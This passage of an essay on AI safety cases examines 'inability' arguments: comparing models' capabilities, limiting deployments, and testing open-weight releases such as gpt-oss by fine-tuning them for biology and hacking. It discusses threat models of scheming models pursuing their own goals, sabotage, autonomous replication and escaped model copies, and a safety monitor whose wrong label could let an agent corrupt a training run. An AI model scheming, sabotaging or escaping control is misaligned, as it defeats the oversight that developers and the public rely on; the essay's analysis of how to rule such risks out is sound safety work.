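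Anthropic's February report contains a partial version of this argument. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sold it with lighter protections against misuse for known weapons, including training it to refuse harmful requests and giving people a way to report vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 also had classifiers that checked conversations in real time. The weaker model needed less protection because it was less capable, but Anthropic did not rely on inability alone for either model.

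Specialised models can be easier to assess. A weather model that produces only maps of temperature and wind cannot write code, send messages or plan, so it has no realistic way to scheme. A model that designs proteins might be equally unable to scheme but could still help a person design a toxin, so inability to scheme does not rule out misuse.

A specialised model can also become part of a more dangerous system. If a general-purpose agent can use the protein model as a tool, the two together may be able to do things that neither could do alone. The agent's developer then has to test the combination, and the earlier argument about the protein model will not help much.

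### Narrow deployments

A developer can still try the deployment-limited version of the argument for a capable model in a restricted job. The developer has to show that the model cannot get around its restrictions, and that none of the actions it can still take could do great damage.

The number of outputs a model can give is a poor guide to the damage it can do. Suppose a company uses a model to label other agents' actions as "safe" or "suspicious", and automatically carries out those labeled safe. The model can give only two answers, but a single wrong one could let another agent corrupt a training run. A spam filter also has only two possible answers, but its worst mistakes are much less serious.

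Use by customers may also be broad. Anthropic's customers may include governments and other AI developers, whose agents could have access to critical systems. Anthropic argues that outside use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company. But it claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from outside use, a weaker claim than it makes about most harm from internal use.

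The main weakness of a deployment-limited argument is that the model's permissions tend to grow. A company might start by letting a customer-service model answer questions, then let it issue refunds, and later let it change customer records and run code to fix faults. Each change may look too small to need a new safety case, but the final system may have little in common with the one the company assessed. The safety case should therefore list the permissions it covers and lapse when someone adds another.

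### A single kind of harm

Even for a powerful model, a developer may be able to rule out one kind of harm if it requires an ability the model clearly lacks. Anthropic made this kind of argument about automated research in early 2026, when it said Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to replace the company's researchers.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Among other problems, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Some of this evidence became available only after the model was released, so Anthropic could not have used it in its release decision.

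METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for faster research. A true claim about one kind of harm can give little reassurance if a slightly different harm requires much less ability.

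The developer also needs an argument for every other harm. If a model cannot design a novel weapon but can break into company networks, it might steal a design or take control of laboratory equipment. An inability claim about weapons has to cover these routes too, so the developer cannot assess the two abilities in complete isolation.

### Models no more capable than an earlier one

A developer may not need to repeat every test if a new model is no more capable than one it has already shown to be safe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1. As METR noted, Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic did not extend it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

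The comparison supports a harm inability argument only if the earlier model was safe because it was incapable, but Anthropic's case for Opus 4 also relied on the model's behaviour and safeguards. A later model with the same abilities might have different goals or run with less monitoring, so its abilities alone would not justify the same conclusion.

The developer also has to compare models on the abilities that matter for the harm. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work and did not give it many general skills. A developer that looked only at the index would underestimate how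 much more useful, and potentially dangerous, Model 2 was in AI research.

Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose a test cannot reliably detect an improvement of less than 5 percentage points, and each of six new models is 4 points better than the one before. The developer could call every new model "no more capable" than its predecessor, even though the sixth is 24 points better than the original. Comparing every new model with the original would reveal the change.

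### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without safeguards or retrain it for a harmful purpose, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Evidence about the original model's goals is still relevant to unmodified copies, but it is not a reliable guide to modified ones. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe even after someone had tried to make it dangerous.

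OpenAI attempted this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges.

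The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. METR reviewed the methodology and published a summary that October.

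The study is a good example for later inability arguments because the testers tried to remove the protections and improve the model themselves. An ordinary test of the released version might have measured how often it refused to help, which is weak evidence of what someone else could make it do. But OpenAI tested only two areas and could use only the training methods and tools it had in 2025. Sabotage and autonomous replication would need their own tests.

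An open-weight model's margin of safety also has to last much longer than a closed model's, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it when new tools appear. If better tools doubled a model's score every year, the model would have to start below one-eighth of the danger threshold to stay under it for three years.

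Open-weight models released in late 2026 are much stronger than gpt-oss. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests.

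These scores cannot establish inability. Coding tests do not measure whether a model can complete an attack or sabotage a company, and fine-tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison with Opus 5.5 does not establish inability either, because Anthropic does not claim that its strongest models are safe through inability alone, so a weaker model can still be dangerous. OpenAI's comparison with o3 was more useful because o3 had stayed below a stated threshold.

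Escaped copies of very large models are harder to run. In late October, The Next Web reported, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, more than eight times the size of the model that the Claude and GPT models copied in the replication tests. Holding Large 4's weights in memory would take at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. This limits how easily the model could spread, but companies and governments can get the hardware, and others can compress the model or rent computers.

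### Does it matter what is already available?

Some developers argue that a new open-weight model adds little danger if equally capable models are already free to download. OpenAI used this reasoning as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss. The argument is reasonable for misuse. Withholding the new model would do little to stop criminals, who could usually download another, and it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

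The argument is weaker for scheming. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal and can pursue it with any sufficiently capable model. A scheming model has its own goal, so each new model adds another chance of harm. If ten equally capable models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of scheming, the chance that at least one schemes is about 40 per cent, even though none adds a new ability. Models trained in similar ways might either all scheme or all not scheme, which would lower the combined chance, but the tenth model could still add to the risk.

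This argument also allows models to become gradually more dangerous, without anyone having to show that the first one was safe. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, then after ten releases the most dangerous model can be about 2.6 times as dangerous as at the start. No developer has made a large change, and each can point to the others' models to justify its own.

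Anthropic partly addresses this problem with its estimate of absolute risk, which assumes that every AI developer has models and practices similar to Anthropic's. A developer of open-weight models could estimate the risk if every company released an equally capable model, and compare that risk with a fixed limit. If such a model could attack weakly defended networks without help, the developer could no longer claim that the model was unable to hack. The developer would have to show that even many copies, improved by other people and running without safeguards, could not cause a catastrophe with such attacks.
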